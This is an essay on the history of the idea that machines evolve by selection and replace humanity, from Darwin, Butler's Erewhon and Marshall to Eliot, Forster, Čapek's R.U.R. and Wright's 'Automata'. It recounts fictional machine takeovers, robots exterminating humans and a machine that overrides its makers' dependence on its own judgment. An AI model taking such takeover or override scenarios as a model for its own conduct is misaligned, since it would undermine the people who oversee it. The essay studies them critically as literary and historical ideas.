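# The idea that machines will evolve and supplant humans, from Samuel Butler to modern AI risk

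## What it means to say that machines evolve

The idea that machines evolve and will take humanity's place is almost as old as the modern theory of evolution. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that people were creating their own successors. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea from there through Victorian essays and novels to the American science fiction magazines of the 1920s and later. Computer scientists and AI risk researchers have since taken up the idea. Some of these writers feared succession, in which machines replace humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth, while others welcomed it.

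Writers who have said that machines evolve did not all mean the same thing by "evolve". In ordinary speech, telephones have evolved if this year's models differ a good deal from those of 1990. Darwin's sense is narrower because it refers to a particular mechanism, natural selection. Much of the disagreement about machines is over whether and how that mechanism applies to them.

### Darwin's three conditions

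In "Natural Selection", the fourth chapter of the *Origin*, Darwin asked his readers to imagine wolves in a country where deer, their fastest prey, have become more common. When food is scarcest, the swiftest and slimmest wolves have the best chance of surviving. They leave more cubs, and some of the cubs inherit their build. Over many generations a new variety of wolf may form, and it may supplant the old one. In natural selection, a population changes because some heritable variants reproduce more than others, without a breeder or the animals themselves intending the change.

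The biologist Richard Lewontin later reduced the argument to what he called its logical skeleton. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation); those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differential reproduction); and parents who contribute heavily to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same (heredity). He wrote that the population will change as long as all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, but thought it needed reworking and offered two new formulations.

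The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Darwin's summary as a generalisation about actual species, but says Lewontin's is best read as a conditional statement that if a population meets the conditions, it can be expected to evolve. Anyone who says that machines evolve in Darwin's sense is therefore making a checkable claim that some population of machines meets those conditions.

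None of the conditions requires genes. Darwin could not have included them, since he did not know how heredity works. Lewontin left them out on principle, because parents and offspring must resemble each other but the resemblance may come through genes, other material in the cell or culture. The conditions do not require life either. Lewontin's best evidence for this came from the laboratory of Sol Spiegelman, an American molecular biologist. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the four chemical building blocks of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added RNA as a template. The enzyme occasionally made copying mistakes, which produced mutants. When the researchers added a substance that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original type took 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. So chemicals in a test tube evolved,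 and the mutant's advantage depended on what else was in the tube.

That experiment is good evidence that the logic applies beyond organisms, but weaker evidence of how far beyond them it applies. In 1970 Lewontin himself remarked that biologists readily accepted selection among units other than individual organisms despite having little direct evidence for it.

### Two designs

Suppose that two machine designs do the same job, and workshops make more of each by copying existing machines. One design has fewer parts and is quicker to assemble, so its numbers grow by 10% a year, while the other's grow by 5%. At the start, only 10 of the 1,000 machines, or 1%, are of the faster-copied design.

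Each year the ratio of fast to slow machines rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. It begins at 10 to 990, which is 1 to 99. For the two designs to draw level, the ratio has to grow 99-fold, and the time *t* that this takes follows from

(1.10/1.05)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 years.

(It is a coincidence that both numbers are 99.) By then there are roughly 125,000 machines of each design. The faster design's share grows slowly at first. It has only about 2.5% of the stock after 20 years, 10% after about 52 years, and 90% after 146 years. The workshops were just filling orders. Nobody in the story wanted this outcome, and it could have happened without anyone noticing.

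The process stops if any one of the three conditions is removed. If there is only one design, the mix of designs cannot change. If both designs grow at 10%, the minority stays at 1%. Without heredity, a new machine might have a one in a hundred chance of being the fast design, whichever machine the workshop had used as its pattern. Fast machines would still serve as patterns more often, but their share would stay at 1%.

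The slower design keeps growing, by about 125-fold, even as it loses its majority. Lewontin pointed out that the core argument for natural selection doesn't require scarcity, although Darwin reached the idea by thinking about overpopulation and people often picture selection as a fight over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster. A small advantage is also enough, given time. With growth rates of 10% and 9%, the faster design would need about 500 years to reach half the population. At the doubling times above, Spiegelman's resistant RNA would go from 1% to half in about 26 minutes.

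The example leaves out the supply of new variants that evolution needs to continue over a long period. Once the faster design makes up nearly the whole stock, change stops until some copy differs in a way that speeds its own copying. Darwin wrote that "unless profitable variations do occur, natural selection can do nothing". If such variations keep occurring, the changes can accumulate along a lineage, a line of machines or organisms in which each derives from earlier ones.

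### Breeders, designers and progress

Darwin arrived at the idea of natural selection through the work of farmers and pigeon fanciers. In breeding, or artificial selection, humans decide which variants reproduce. The mechanism is otherwise the same, but Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good," while natural selection preserves what is good for the creature itself. He also argued that natural selection cannot alter one species purely for the benefit of another. He had searched works of natural history for a counterexample and found none that was sound.

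This difference matters a great deal for machines. Breeders who control which machines get copied can keep the useful and docile ones, as far as they can identify them. Darwin noted that human breeders can act only on traits they can see. Under natural selection, a trait that helps people would last only if it also helped the machines that had it to multiply, or at least did not hinder them.

The line between breeding and natural selection is not sharp. Darwin described a kind of breeding he called unconscious selection, in which dog owners try to keep the best dogs without intending to change the breed, but change it anyway. Purchases of machinery look much like this. A mill owner picks the better loom for this year's cloth without considering what looms should be like in a century. This counts as breeding because humans decide which variants get copied, but it resembles natural selection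 because no one chooses the long-run result. The arithmetic is the same whether the faster of the two designs spreads because buyers prefer it, which is unconscious selection, or only because it takes less time to assemble, which is closer to natural selection.

Machines also differ from animals in where their variations come from. Half a century before the *Origin*, the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had proposed that creatures pass on traits they acquire during life, so that an animal that strengthens a limb by use has young with stronger limbs. Biologists now hold that the variations in living things come mostly from mutations, copying errors that arise whether or not they help. Engineering looks more like what Lamarck described. An engineer sees a bearing fail in service, thickens it, and puts the thicker bearing into the drawings for the next model.

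A population of machines can meet Lewontin's conditions even if designers produce its variants, because the conditions don't specify where variation comes from. Critics who object that "evolution" is then a mere figure of speech for design are partly right, since designers' foresight can reduce how much selection explains. If engineers always knew in advance which change would succeed, their knowledge would leave very little for selection to explain. The more often they guess wrong and leave users and markets to sort the results, the more selection explains.

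Darwin's theory also doesn't equate evolution with progress, as the popular picture does. Darwin Online, which compares the wording of the *Origin*'s successive editions, records how he explained why more highly developed forms had not exterminated the lower ones everywhere. From 1861 his answer was that natural selection "includes no necessary and universal law of advancement or development". It only takes advantage of variations that benefit a creature in its own circumstances, and a simple organism may gain nothing from becoming more complex. Darwin Online also records that in 1869 he added "the Survival of the Fittest" to his definition of natural selection, which confused the matter somewhat because "fittest" sounds like praise. In the theory, it means only having the traits that leave the most descendants in a particular environment.

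Lewontin described tumours as natural selection among cells. Some cells escape the normal controls on division, reproduce very fast and crowd out their neighbours, even though this may kill the patient. Similarly, the machine design that grows by 10% a year might be the worse machine.

### Watches, looms and boats

Before anyone could apply this theory to machines, people had to be able to imagine a machine with offspring. The English clergyman William Paley did so in *Natural Theology* (1802), a book best known for its argument that a watch found on a heath implies a watchmaker, as living things imply God. Paley then supposed that the watch had the "unexpected property" of producing, in the course of its movement, another watch like itself. This is self-reproduction, in which a machine or group of machines makes a new machine of the same kind. Paley thought the discovery would only increase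 the finder's admiration for the original maker. His watches have heredity but no variation, so they could never give rise to a different watch.

Forty years of industrial growth made the notion less fanciful. The Victorian Web reports that Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, visited Manchester in 1843 and was fascinated by its industry and dismayed by its poverty. In his novel *Coningsby*, published the next year, the young hero tours the city's cotton mills. The narrator calls the machine a "supernatural slave", full of energy yet free of passion and emotion, and asks why anyone should say that it does not live, when it breathes smoke and moves more regularly than a man. He adds that the greatest mystery in the mills is the sight of "machines making machines", which fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation".

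Disraeli does not say what the speculation is. A few lines earlier he describes the same machines as having "existence without life", so the passage does not set out a doctrine. He was right that machines helped make other machines. But a lathe that cuts parts for a loom is not making another lathe, and he wrote nothing about inheritance or about one kind of machine displacing another.

Darwin's book supplied what was missing, and it appeared in circles where people already talked about both subjects. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, recounts that Darwin once attended a soirée given by the mathematician Charles Babbage and watched a demonstration of his mechanical calculator. Within a year of the *Origin*, the American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, reviewed it for the *Atlantic Monthly*. His review, *Darwin on the Origin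 of Species*, compares variation in living things to the changes people make to their boats, such as a new rig or rudder. "If boats could engender, the variations would doubtless be propagated", Gray wrote, as they are in cattle. In his comparison, old boats wear out or sink, and the best sorts survive for each use. The first simple boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between become extinct.

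*Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this as perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the development of technology, but cautions that Gray was not necessarily thinking about self-reproducing machines. He was explaining Darwin, and he put the crucial step in the conditional. He also blurred Darwin's careful distinction between natural selection and breeding. In Gray's account the best boats "would be chosen for each particular use", evidently by the people who sail them, which is breeding in Darwin's usage, but Gray calls it natural selection. Gray also observed that when steam arrived, it was wiser to build a new vessel on a modified plan, which he likened to the separate creation of a species. He saw no reason why gradual variation and separate creation should exclude each other.

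A few years after Butler's letter, Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, described machines evolving without humans selecting them. In a paper of about 1867 for a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a learning machine that could make others like itself, as Paley's watch did. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Taylor and Dorin quote his conclusion that natural selection "would thus be in full operation". He was right by Lewontin's standard, because his machines meet all three conditions. The paper had almost no influence on how the idea later developed, because it was not in print until 1994.

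### Four points of dispute

Gray's boats and Marshall's machine already differ in ways that divide later writers.

Writers disagree about what evolves. It might be the physical machine, the design, technology as a whole, or anything whose nature affects how often it gets copied, which some later writers call a replicator. The choice matters because selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin cites a mould in which abnormal particles multiply inside the cells at the expense of normal ones, even though a mould with only abnormal particles dies.

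Writers also disagree about who, if anyone, does the selecting. Sailors choose among Gray's boats, but nobody chooses among Marshall's machines. If humans do the selecting, they might select differently or stop. But people can make every choice and still not control where the choices lead, as in unconscious selection.

The three conditions do not require machines to reproduce without human help. Spiegelman's RNA relied on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied, and Darwin described red clover as depending on visits from bumblebees to set seed. Unaided reproduction would, however, change the balance of power between people and machines. Clover dies out if the bees stay away, and machines that need people to build them would likewise die out if people refused to do so.

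The last disagreement is over whether succession would be a loss, and biology cannot settle it. The fittest are only those that leave the most descendants, so displacing humanity would not make machines better or worse than humans. People who welcome the prospect have to explain what is valuable about human beings and why machines would carry it on, while those who dread it have to explain what would be missing.

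## Samuel Butler: machines evolve through the humans who build them

Samuel Butler wrote about the evolution of machines four times in nine years: in a newspaper letter in 1863, in two essays in July 1865, and in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* in 1872. His machines improve because people choose among them, unlike Marshall's imaginary machines, which multiplied without anyone choosing. Butler argued that making these choices would not keep people in charge.

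Butler had a good understanding of Darwin's theory before he applied it to machines. In December 1862 the *Press* of Christchurch printed his anonymous dialogue on the *Origin*, later collected with his other New Zealand writings in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker illustrates natural selection with the cats that settlers had brought to the province, saying that hunger culls them much as a farmer culls a flock. Darwin received a copy and, probably in March 1863, recommended it to a magazine editor for its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. So Butler knew the difference between natural selection and human choice when he replaced one with the other in his account of machines a few months later.

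### The letter of 1863

Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the *Press* on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". He began by contrasting the slow change of animals and plants with the "gigantic strides" of machinery, which had advanced from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He concluded that machines were a new kingdom of life, which had followed the animals as the animals had followed the plants, and that the machines of 1863 were only its early prototypes.

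Butler wrote that among machines, "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. This is a form of breeding, since people keep making the machines that serve them and stop making the rest. He looked for traces of descent in machines, like the useless organs that reveal an animal's ancestry, and found one on his tobacco pipe. The small bump under the bowl had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot pipe from marking the table. He thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly, though he added that people make mistakes in selecting and that natural selection, in the long run, never does.

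Butler argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. Every day they gave machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Over the ages, humans would become the inferior race, in self-control as well as strength. Machines would feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, so people would look up to them as models. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

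Butler expected this life to be comfortable. He argued that machines will treat humans kindly for as long as they need humans in order to exist, a claim that may be called Butler's conjecture. People depend on their horses and cattle, he wrote, and on the whole treat them well. If every other animal in Great Britain died and the country could not trade, a fearful number of people would die. Machines would be as badly off, or worse, if humanity vanished, because they would need people to deliver their young, feed and repair them, and make their corpses into new machines.

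The comparison with livestock gives less reason to expect kindness from machines than Butler suggested. Farmers need their flocks but still kill individual sheep. Butler answered that machines cannot eat people and claimed, deadpan, that being raised for meat has made animals happier. He was also inconsistent about how long machines would depend on humans. He wrote that their reproduction would remain "always in our hands", but a few lines later he allowed that they might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because people have an interest in helping them do so. Once that happened, his argument would give no reason to expect kindness.

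Butler promised his readers a comfortable servitude under morally superior masters, but then called on them to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. He assumed, without arguing that succession would be a loss, that anyone who wished the species well would fight it. If readers objected that nobody could now do without machines, he wrote, this proved "that the mischief is already done". He was describing a human dependence on machines so deep that people cannot give them up without ruin.

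This last argument is hard to answer on its own terms, since anyone who refuses to break the machines because too much depends on them has conceded Butler's point. But Butler equates dependence with enslavement, and by that standard people were already enslaved to wheat.

### Machines as limbs

Butler returned to England in 1864 and soon afterwards sent the *Press* a reply to his own letter. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work") appeared on 29 July 1865. The narrator says a late glass of hot whisky and water has put him in a prophetic mood. He then says that "a previous correspondent of this paper" (Butler himself) was wrong to treat machines as creatures with lives of their own and to expect them to triumph over humanity.

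In this essay Butler held that machines are parts of people. He wrote that animals' limbs took shape over millions of years through causes that the animals neither controlled nor understood. Then an ape learned to carry a stick, which helped its descendants to walk upright and served as a weapon and later as a lever. From that point humans could deliberately add limbs to their bodies, because they had hands to hold them. Bees are "poorly off for hands" and could not do this, which Butler thought was why their civilisation had hardly changed. In his account, an umbrella is an organ for keeping clothes dry, a pocket-book holds its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler called a human with such additions a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

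The essay also changes what evolves. In 1863 Butler had given machines their own lineages, but here he treated them as new human limbs, which natural selection preserved and society absorbed. Each generation is therefore the child of the plough, the ship and the printing press as well as of its parents. On this view machines cannot supplant humans, since a man's arm cannot replace him. Butler instead saw a division among humans. He wrote that those who can pay for a passage to England have longer legs than those who cannot, and he called the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". He added that he was measuring only organisation and did not mean that a man who commands a thousand horsepower is better than a man who commands one.

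Butler claimed that a people stops changing when it stops inventing, but his evidence was an assertion that Chinese civilisation was as fixed as that of the ants, which was based on prejudice rather than observation. His reasoning also has a gap, because calling a machine a limb assumes that it works for the person who uses it, which is the point Cellarius had disputed.

Butler may have returned to the idea of machine successors after rejecting it. On 1 July 1865, four weeks before "Lucubratio Ebria" came out, a London paper called the *Reasoner* published "The Mechanical Creation", his rewritten and enlarged version of the 1863 letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin* says that he wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" first, but that it appeared later because it had further to travel. The idea of machines as limbs lasted longer in his own thinking. In a 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled that "Lucubratio Ebria"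 treated machines "from a different point of view", and he credited that view with leading him to the theory in *Life and Habit* (1877).

### The Book of the Machines

In *Erewhon*, a traveller finds a country that gave up most of its machinery centuries ago, after a learned professor persuaded its people that machines would supplant them. The chapters headed *The Machines* consist mainly of extracts from the professor's treatise, followed by the one serious reply to it. The treatise expands on Butler's 1863 letter, and the reply repeats "Lucubratio Ebria", in places almost word for word.

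One of the professor's new arguments answers the objection that machines cannot become a form of life because they have no reproductive system. He grants that nobody will see two steam engines with their young playing about the door of the shed. But he counts any system for reproduction as a reproductive system, and other machines help to make nearly all machines. When it is objected that humans make them do this, he replies that nobody denies that red clover has a reproductive system just because it needs the bumblebee to reproduce. He argues that humans are part of the machines' reproductive system, as the bee is part of the clover's.

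A critic might still object that machines do not produce their own kind, since thimbles, for example, do not make thimbles. The professor answers that hardly any creature does so directly. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. This reply is weak because the egg does eventually become a butterfly, while a thimble never turns into anything that makes thimbles.

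His idea of collective reproduction is much better. Most ants and bees leave breeding to a few members of the colony, and machines could divide the labour in a similar way, with some classes of machine reproducing and the rest doing other work. He argues that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", and that people are wrong to think of it as a single thing. Special machines make each part of a steam engine, and another department puts the parts together. Machines and the people who attend to them together make more machines of every class, though no engine has ever made another engine. This is a fair description of how industry worked in 1872, and it means that machines can reproduce even if no single machine can copy itself.

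The comparison with bees and clover leaves open how machines inherit their form. A new engine resembles an old one mostly because engineers have drawings and know how to read them. The professor comes close to conceding this when he says that people stripped of every machine would be extinct in six weeks. He also has to take away "all knowledge of mechanical laws", since otherwise they would start building again. If machines inherit their form partly through human knowledge, people do far more for them than bees do for clover.

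Another objection is that machines must always remain servants, because a machine that stops being useful to people soon dies out. The professor accepts that useless machines die out, but replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that animals improve because they struggle with one another and the stronger ones breed. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them by competing in business. Anyone who uses inferior machines, or fails to replace old ones with better ones, falls behind his rivals and may be ruined.

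Unlike the letter of 1863, *The Machines* explains why the breeders cannot simply stop breeding. The professor writes as though the machines had planned this ("they serve that they may rule"), but his argument does not depend on a plan. He also remarks that machines do not mind when people scrap a whole race of them, provided that a better race takes its place. That is, competition favours the improvement of machinery in general, whatever happens to any particular machine or type.

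He also denies that human free will breaks the chain. An engine must run as long as it has steam, and its driver, though he seems able to stop it whenever he likes, does so only where his employers or an obstacle on the line require it. He obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, as he supplies the engine with coal and water. Even if the professor is wrong that all human action is determined, most people who work with machines are in no position to decide whether the machines should run.

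The professor takes human dependence on machines seriously, so he does not repeat the 1863 demand to destroy them all. He says that steam has allowed the population to grow, and that suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without adding any food. He wants to destroy as many machines as people can spare, and to do it soon, because he thinks waiting would increase the suffering.

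Butler's conjecture reappears in *The Machines*, sometimes in the wording of 1863, but the professor now attributes it to people he despises. They say that humans have nothing to fear as long as they remain "in any way profitable to the machines", that the change will be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. The professor calls such a future dishonourable but does not try to show that the forecast is false. He finds the thought that his descendants will be surpassed as unbearable as the thought that even one of his remote ancestors was not human. Butler gives him a good argument about competition, but this is a very bad reason for objecting to the outcome. Any reader who accepted Darwin knew that their remote ancestors had not been human, and most such readers had presumably kept their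 self-respect.

The critic who regards machines as limbs sees another danger. Machines might make people's powers so equal that the physically weak would survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body shrank to a useless remnant and a person was "nothing but soul and mechanism". He lost the argument to the professor, who had asked his country to destroy all improvements from the last three hundred years. The professor would have preferred five hundred and warned that fewer than three hundred would not be enough. After much bargaining, the Erewhonians settled on 271 years and banned further invention. When the traveller arrives some four centuries later, the railway station is a ruin, and his hosts want his watch for their museum of old machines.

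### How seriously Butler meant it

Several reviewers of the first edition took the machine chapters for an attack on Darwin, an attempt to show that his reasoning could prove anything. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, also published in 1872. He wrote that he had "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory and had expected readers to misunderstand him, but preferred not to weaken the chapters by explaining them. The dialogue of 1862 makes his denial believable, because he had defended Darwin in print for years before he had reviewers to placate.

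The same preface gives less support to reading Butler as a prophet. He described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that they were aimed at another book, which he would not name. So by his own account, he meant at least part of the professor's reasoning to be plausible but wrong. In 1901 he wrote that he was not particularly proud of this preface and attributed it to an inexperienced writer whose head had been turned by success, but he did not withdraw its claims.

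*Babbage Meets Darwin* takes the professor's views as representative of Butler's own because they grew out of his earlier articles. That inference is shaky, because Butler also wrote those articles under personas, one as Cellarius and one as a man with a glass of whisky, and the articles contradict each other. Critics have disagreed over whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired and learned from Butler, called him "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart.

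Other readers have looked for Butler's targets in Victorian society. Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, notes that the Erewhonians argued for several years over a type of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, before they settled on a cut-off for banned machines that just included it. In Victorian England, many poor people earned enough with a mangle to stay out of the workhouse. Gillott therefore reads its destruction as a comment on the Poor Law of 1834, and also as a sign that Butler shared the hope of improving the human stock by letting the unfit fail. The link to the workhouse is plausible, and Gillott supports it with novels and magazines of the period. The eugenic reading is less convincing because it rests so much on one household appliance. The passage can also be read more simply, as a joke about committees.

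Whatever Butler believed, some of his arguments could hold even if others fail. The most likely to be "specious" are his analogies, in which engines have stomachs, offspring and corpses. His argument from competition does not depend on them. If owners who refuse better machines lose their business to owners who accept them, machinery will keep advancing whether or not anyone thinks of it as alive.

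### Marshall's machine without a breeder

Alfred Marshall came to the idea of machine evolution through the study of the mind. Around 1867, in his paper "Ye Machine", he asked how much of what minds do could be done by mechanism alone. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he drew on contemporary psychology, Babbage's calculating machines, and evolutionary ideas taken more from the philosopher Herbert Spencer than from Darwin.

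Marshall imagined a device with many wheels inside that could sense its surroundings and act on them. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a light, loose band. When one of them turned again, the band would tend to pull the other round too, and each repetition would tighten it. The machine would thus come to associate things it had encountered together, which is a simple form of learning. It could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall then added a second set of wheels, which he called the Cerebrum, so that the machine could work through a series of future events before acting.

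Marshall added reproduction with natural selection as another source of instinct, which the machines would inherit and build up over generations. Butler's professor argues that buyers and competing manufacturers decide which machines have successors. Marshall's machines need only find fuel and keep running. Since they don't depend on buyers, people could not redirect their evolution by demanding different machines.

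Butler's conjecture would not protect anyone from such machines either, because they would not depend on humans for fuel or offspring. But Marshall suggested that machines might also become good through natural selection, which could help them develop cooperation, the ability to communicate ideas, and even strong sympathy and moral character. The machines in Butler's letter, by contrast, are good only because they lack the passions that lead people astray, and they are kind to people only because they need people.

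Marshall achieved this independence by assuming the hardest part, self-reproduction. He took it from Paley's watch in a single sentence and did not say how a machine could build another. Butler, for all his joking, had looked at how factories made engines and had found people at every stage. In *Erewhon* the professor counts the miners, the coal merchants and the crews of the coal ships as an army of servants employed by the machines. Marshall thought that a sufficiently powerful machine might discover laws of nature unknown to humans and dig its own coal where nobody knew there was any.

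## Novels, plays and stories from George Eliot to John W. Campbell

Marshall's machine remained almost unknown outside a Cambridge discussion club. Most readers met the idea of machines that multiply without human help in fiction, starting with a short chapter that George Eliot published in 1879. Over about the next half-century, a playwright and several story writers imagined machines replacing or ruining humanity in very different ways. Some had machines design their own successors, which Butler had not done, but most left out his explanation of why people would let machines replace them.

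### Successors without awareness

George Eliot was the pen name of the novelist Mary Ann Evans. Her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, is a set of essays by an imaginary scholar. In the chapter *Shadows of the Coming Race*, Theophrastus argues with his friend Trost, who keeps promising that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work. Theophrastus fears that machinery will do more than that. He has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins one by one and send each to the right or the left. He has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, and he supposes that someone will improve it until it finds true premises too.

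Trost replies that machines are only limbs, which people must build, feed and supervise. "When we cease, they cease," he says. Theophrastus answers with Trost's own belief that machines will need less and less attention as they improve. If so, he says, there might eventually be one that finds its own materials, repairs itself and reproduces "by some process of fission or budding". People might design this ability, or it might arise by accident, since every new structure does things its inventor did not foresee. Natural selection would then drive humans out, as nobody in Eliot's chapter controls how the machines reproduce.

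Humanity would already be in a poor state by then. Machines would take the humblest work first, and Theophrastus doubts that everyone who lost it would be fit for anything higher. Most people would become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and have few, sickly children. The inventors and calculators would last longest, but they would wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines discovered. Trost expects the opposite. He says that if someone could clean the streets of London by pressing a brass button, many minds would be free for science, and machines would open up more questions than those minds could ever exhaust. That may be true, but it does not answer Theophrastus, because the machines might be better at the new work too.

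Eliot went further than Butler, whose machines of 1863 lacked jealousy and greed, and imagined machines with no experience of any kind. In their parliament, one member discharges an electric current at another "entirely without animosity", and they carry out processes as intricate as human language with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Theophrastus calls consciousness an "idle parasite", meaning that it accompanies what bodies do without causing any of it. If he is right, a machine could do everything a person does without feeling anything.

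It does not follow that the successors would feel nothing. If consciousness has no effects, natural selection can neither favour nor remove it, and whether the machines were conscious would depend on which kinds of matter produce consciousness. If consciousness is useful, selection might give it to machines as well. Eliot distanced herself from the theory. Trost denies that the premises are his, and Theophrastus says that nobody really holds them and compares them to walking on one's head for a show. Still, the chapter makes succession look worse than Butler did, because he promised morally superior masters, whereas Eliot's planet would have no conscious beings for whom anything could go well.

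Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, and he had some grounds. Trost makes the same argument about limbs as the professor's critic in *Erewhon*, and in both books human bodies waste away as machines take over their work. *Babbage Meets Darwin* argues that Eliot could have reached these ideas independently. She read the *Origin* within days of its publication, had been a close friend of Herbert Spencer since the early 1850s, and got to know Darwin and his family in the late 1860s. Her partner, George Henry Lewes, had also written about whether animals are machines and whether feeling causes anything in living bodies.

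This evidence shows that Eliot could have reached these ideas without Butler, but not that she did. His novel had been in print for seven years. Lewes looks like the closer source for the passages on consciousness, and Butler for the exchange about limbs. Theophrastus says that the ideas "seem to be flying about in the air with other germs", which Eliot might have written whether or not she had borrowed them. If she did borrow, she changed a good deal. Her machine splits or buds by itself, without the factories and competing owners of *Erewhon*.

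### Decay through comfort

E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* finds traces of that influence in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People in the story live underground in private quarters, where one global Machine meets all their bodily needs. They devote themselves to intellectual life, and their bodies degenerate. The Machine does not reproduce. Forster mentions in passing that it has evolved new tubes for food, medicine and music, but he does not develop the idea. A "mending apparatus" keeps the Machine running until the apparatus itself falls into disrepair, and an apocalyptic collapse follows.

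Forster reversed Trost's formula, since his people die when their machine stops. He described how the dependence that worried Butler's professor could end in ruin without any machine being hostile. Darwin's theory has little bearing on the story, because there is only one Machine and so no population in which one variant could outbreed another.

The American writer John W. Campbell, later an influential editor of science fiction, told a gentler version in "The Machine", which he published in 1935 as Don A. Stuart. A human-like people on another planet design a thinking machine and order it to make better versions of itself. From then on, the machine controls its own improvement, and it eventually provides for all their basic needs. The people lose their intelligence, their manners and their ability to look after themselves, and they treat the machine as a god. It concludes that its presence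 is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it.

Butler's conjecture gives no reason to expect this kindness, because Campbell's machine does not need the people it looks after. Campbell seems simply to have given it good intentions. Even so, the story is not very reassuring about human dependence. The machine decides to end it because the people, who had every reason to do so themselves, are no longer capable of that decision.

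### The struggle over the formula

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it was first performed the following year. It introduced the word "robot". According to Glenn's *Radium-Age Robots* (2010), Čapek's brother Josef coined the word from the Czech for serf labour. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes robots from a synthetic living material rather than metal. They have a human shape but no feelings, and they cannot reproduce. The company sells them around the world as cheap workers, and its general manager hopes to free humanity from work altogether.

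Robots do most of the factory's work, so as a group they already build more robots, much as Butler's machines collectively build more machines. But humans hold the senior posts and keep the formula for the living material in a safe, out of reach of competitors and the robots. The manager's wife, Helena, wants the robots to be more human, and one of the scientists makes some that can feel pain and irritation. These robots come to despise their masters and lead a revolt. Human births have meanwhile collapsed, and soon the only people left alive are inside the factory, surrounded by robots. The survivors can bargain only with the formula, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors.

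Taylor and Dorin compare the formula to the robots' DNA. The comparison is good, except that an animal carries its DNA in its own cells, where nobody can withhold it. Butler's engines likewise depended on engineers' drawings, but Čapek put the essential knowledge into a single document, so one side could keep it from the other. Joseph Kelleam later built a story, "Rust" (1939), around the danger that robots might be unable to reproduce. Its robots have outlived humanity, and they try but fail to make more of their kind before they corrode.

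The formula comes too late as a defence, though, because the people in the factory can threaten the robots only with eventual extinction, and the robots can kill them that same night. Control over reproduction limits the number and kind of future machines but does nothing about those that already exist. The company could have protected humanity much earlier by making fewer robots, but its business was selling them.

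In the epilogue, Čapek let the robots reproduce without the formula. Glenn recounts that Alquist, the last human, finds two robots of a newer model who have fallen in love, and sends them out to be fruitful and multiply. The robots exterminated humanity out of irritation, but love makes them worthy to replace it. Both feelings arose from a scientist's deliberate changes to the robots rather than from natural selection, though he did not intend the results. Čapek also softened the loss of humanity in a way that Eliot had ruled out, because the robots carry on something that people value.

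### Machines that design their offspring

In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which *Weird Tales* published in September 1929, machines come to design and build their own offspring. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Wright, S Fowler* describes the story as a trilogy of parables. In the first part, as Glenn summarises it, a distinguished scientist tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over what humans regard as their own privileges. In the second, intelligent machines are everywhere and children have become rare. In the third, one of the last people on Earth is drawing a picture, a task that still needs human imagination, and faces execution because he does not finish it properly. By this time people survive only while they are useful, like the engines that Butler's manufacturers scrapped once they had no more use for them.

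Wright presented the takeover as the next stage of evolution. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, only a war that destroyed the world's machinery could have prevented it in the story. This is close to Butler's call in 1863 to destroy every machine. But Wright also detested birth control, as SF Encyclopedia notes, and this accounts for the shortage of children in his story at least as much as any argument about machines does. When he reprinted "Automata" in 1932, he put it with other stories under the heading "Where the New Gods Lead". The new gods were Comfort and Cowardice, which suggests he blamed people more than machines.

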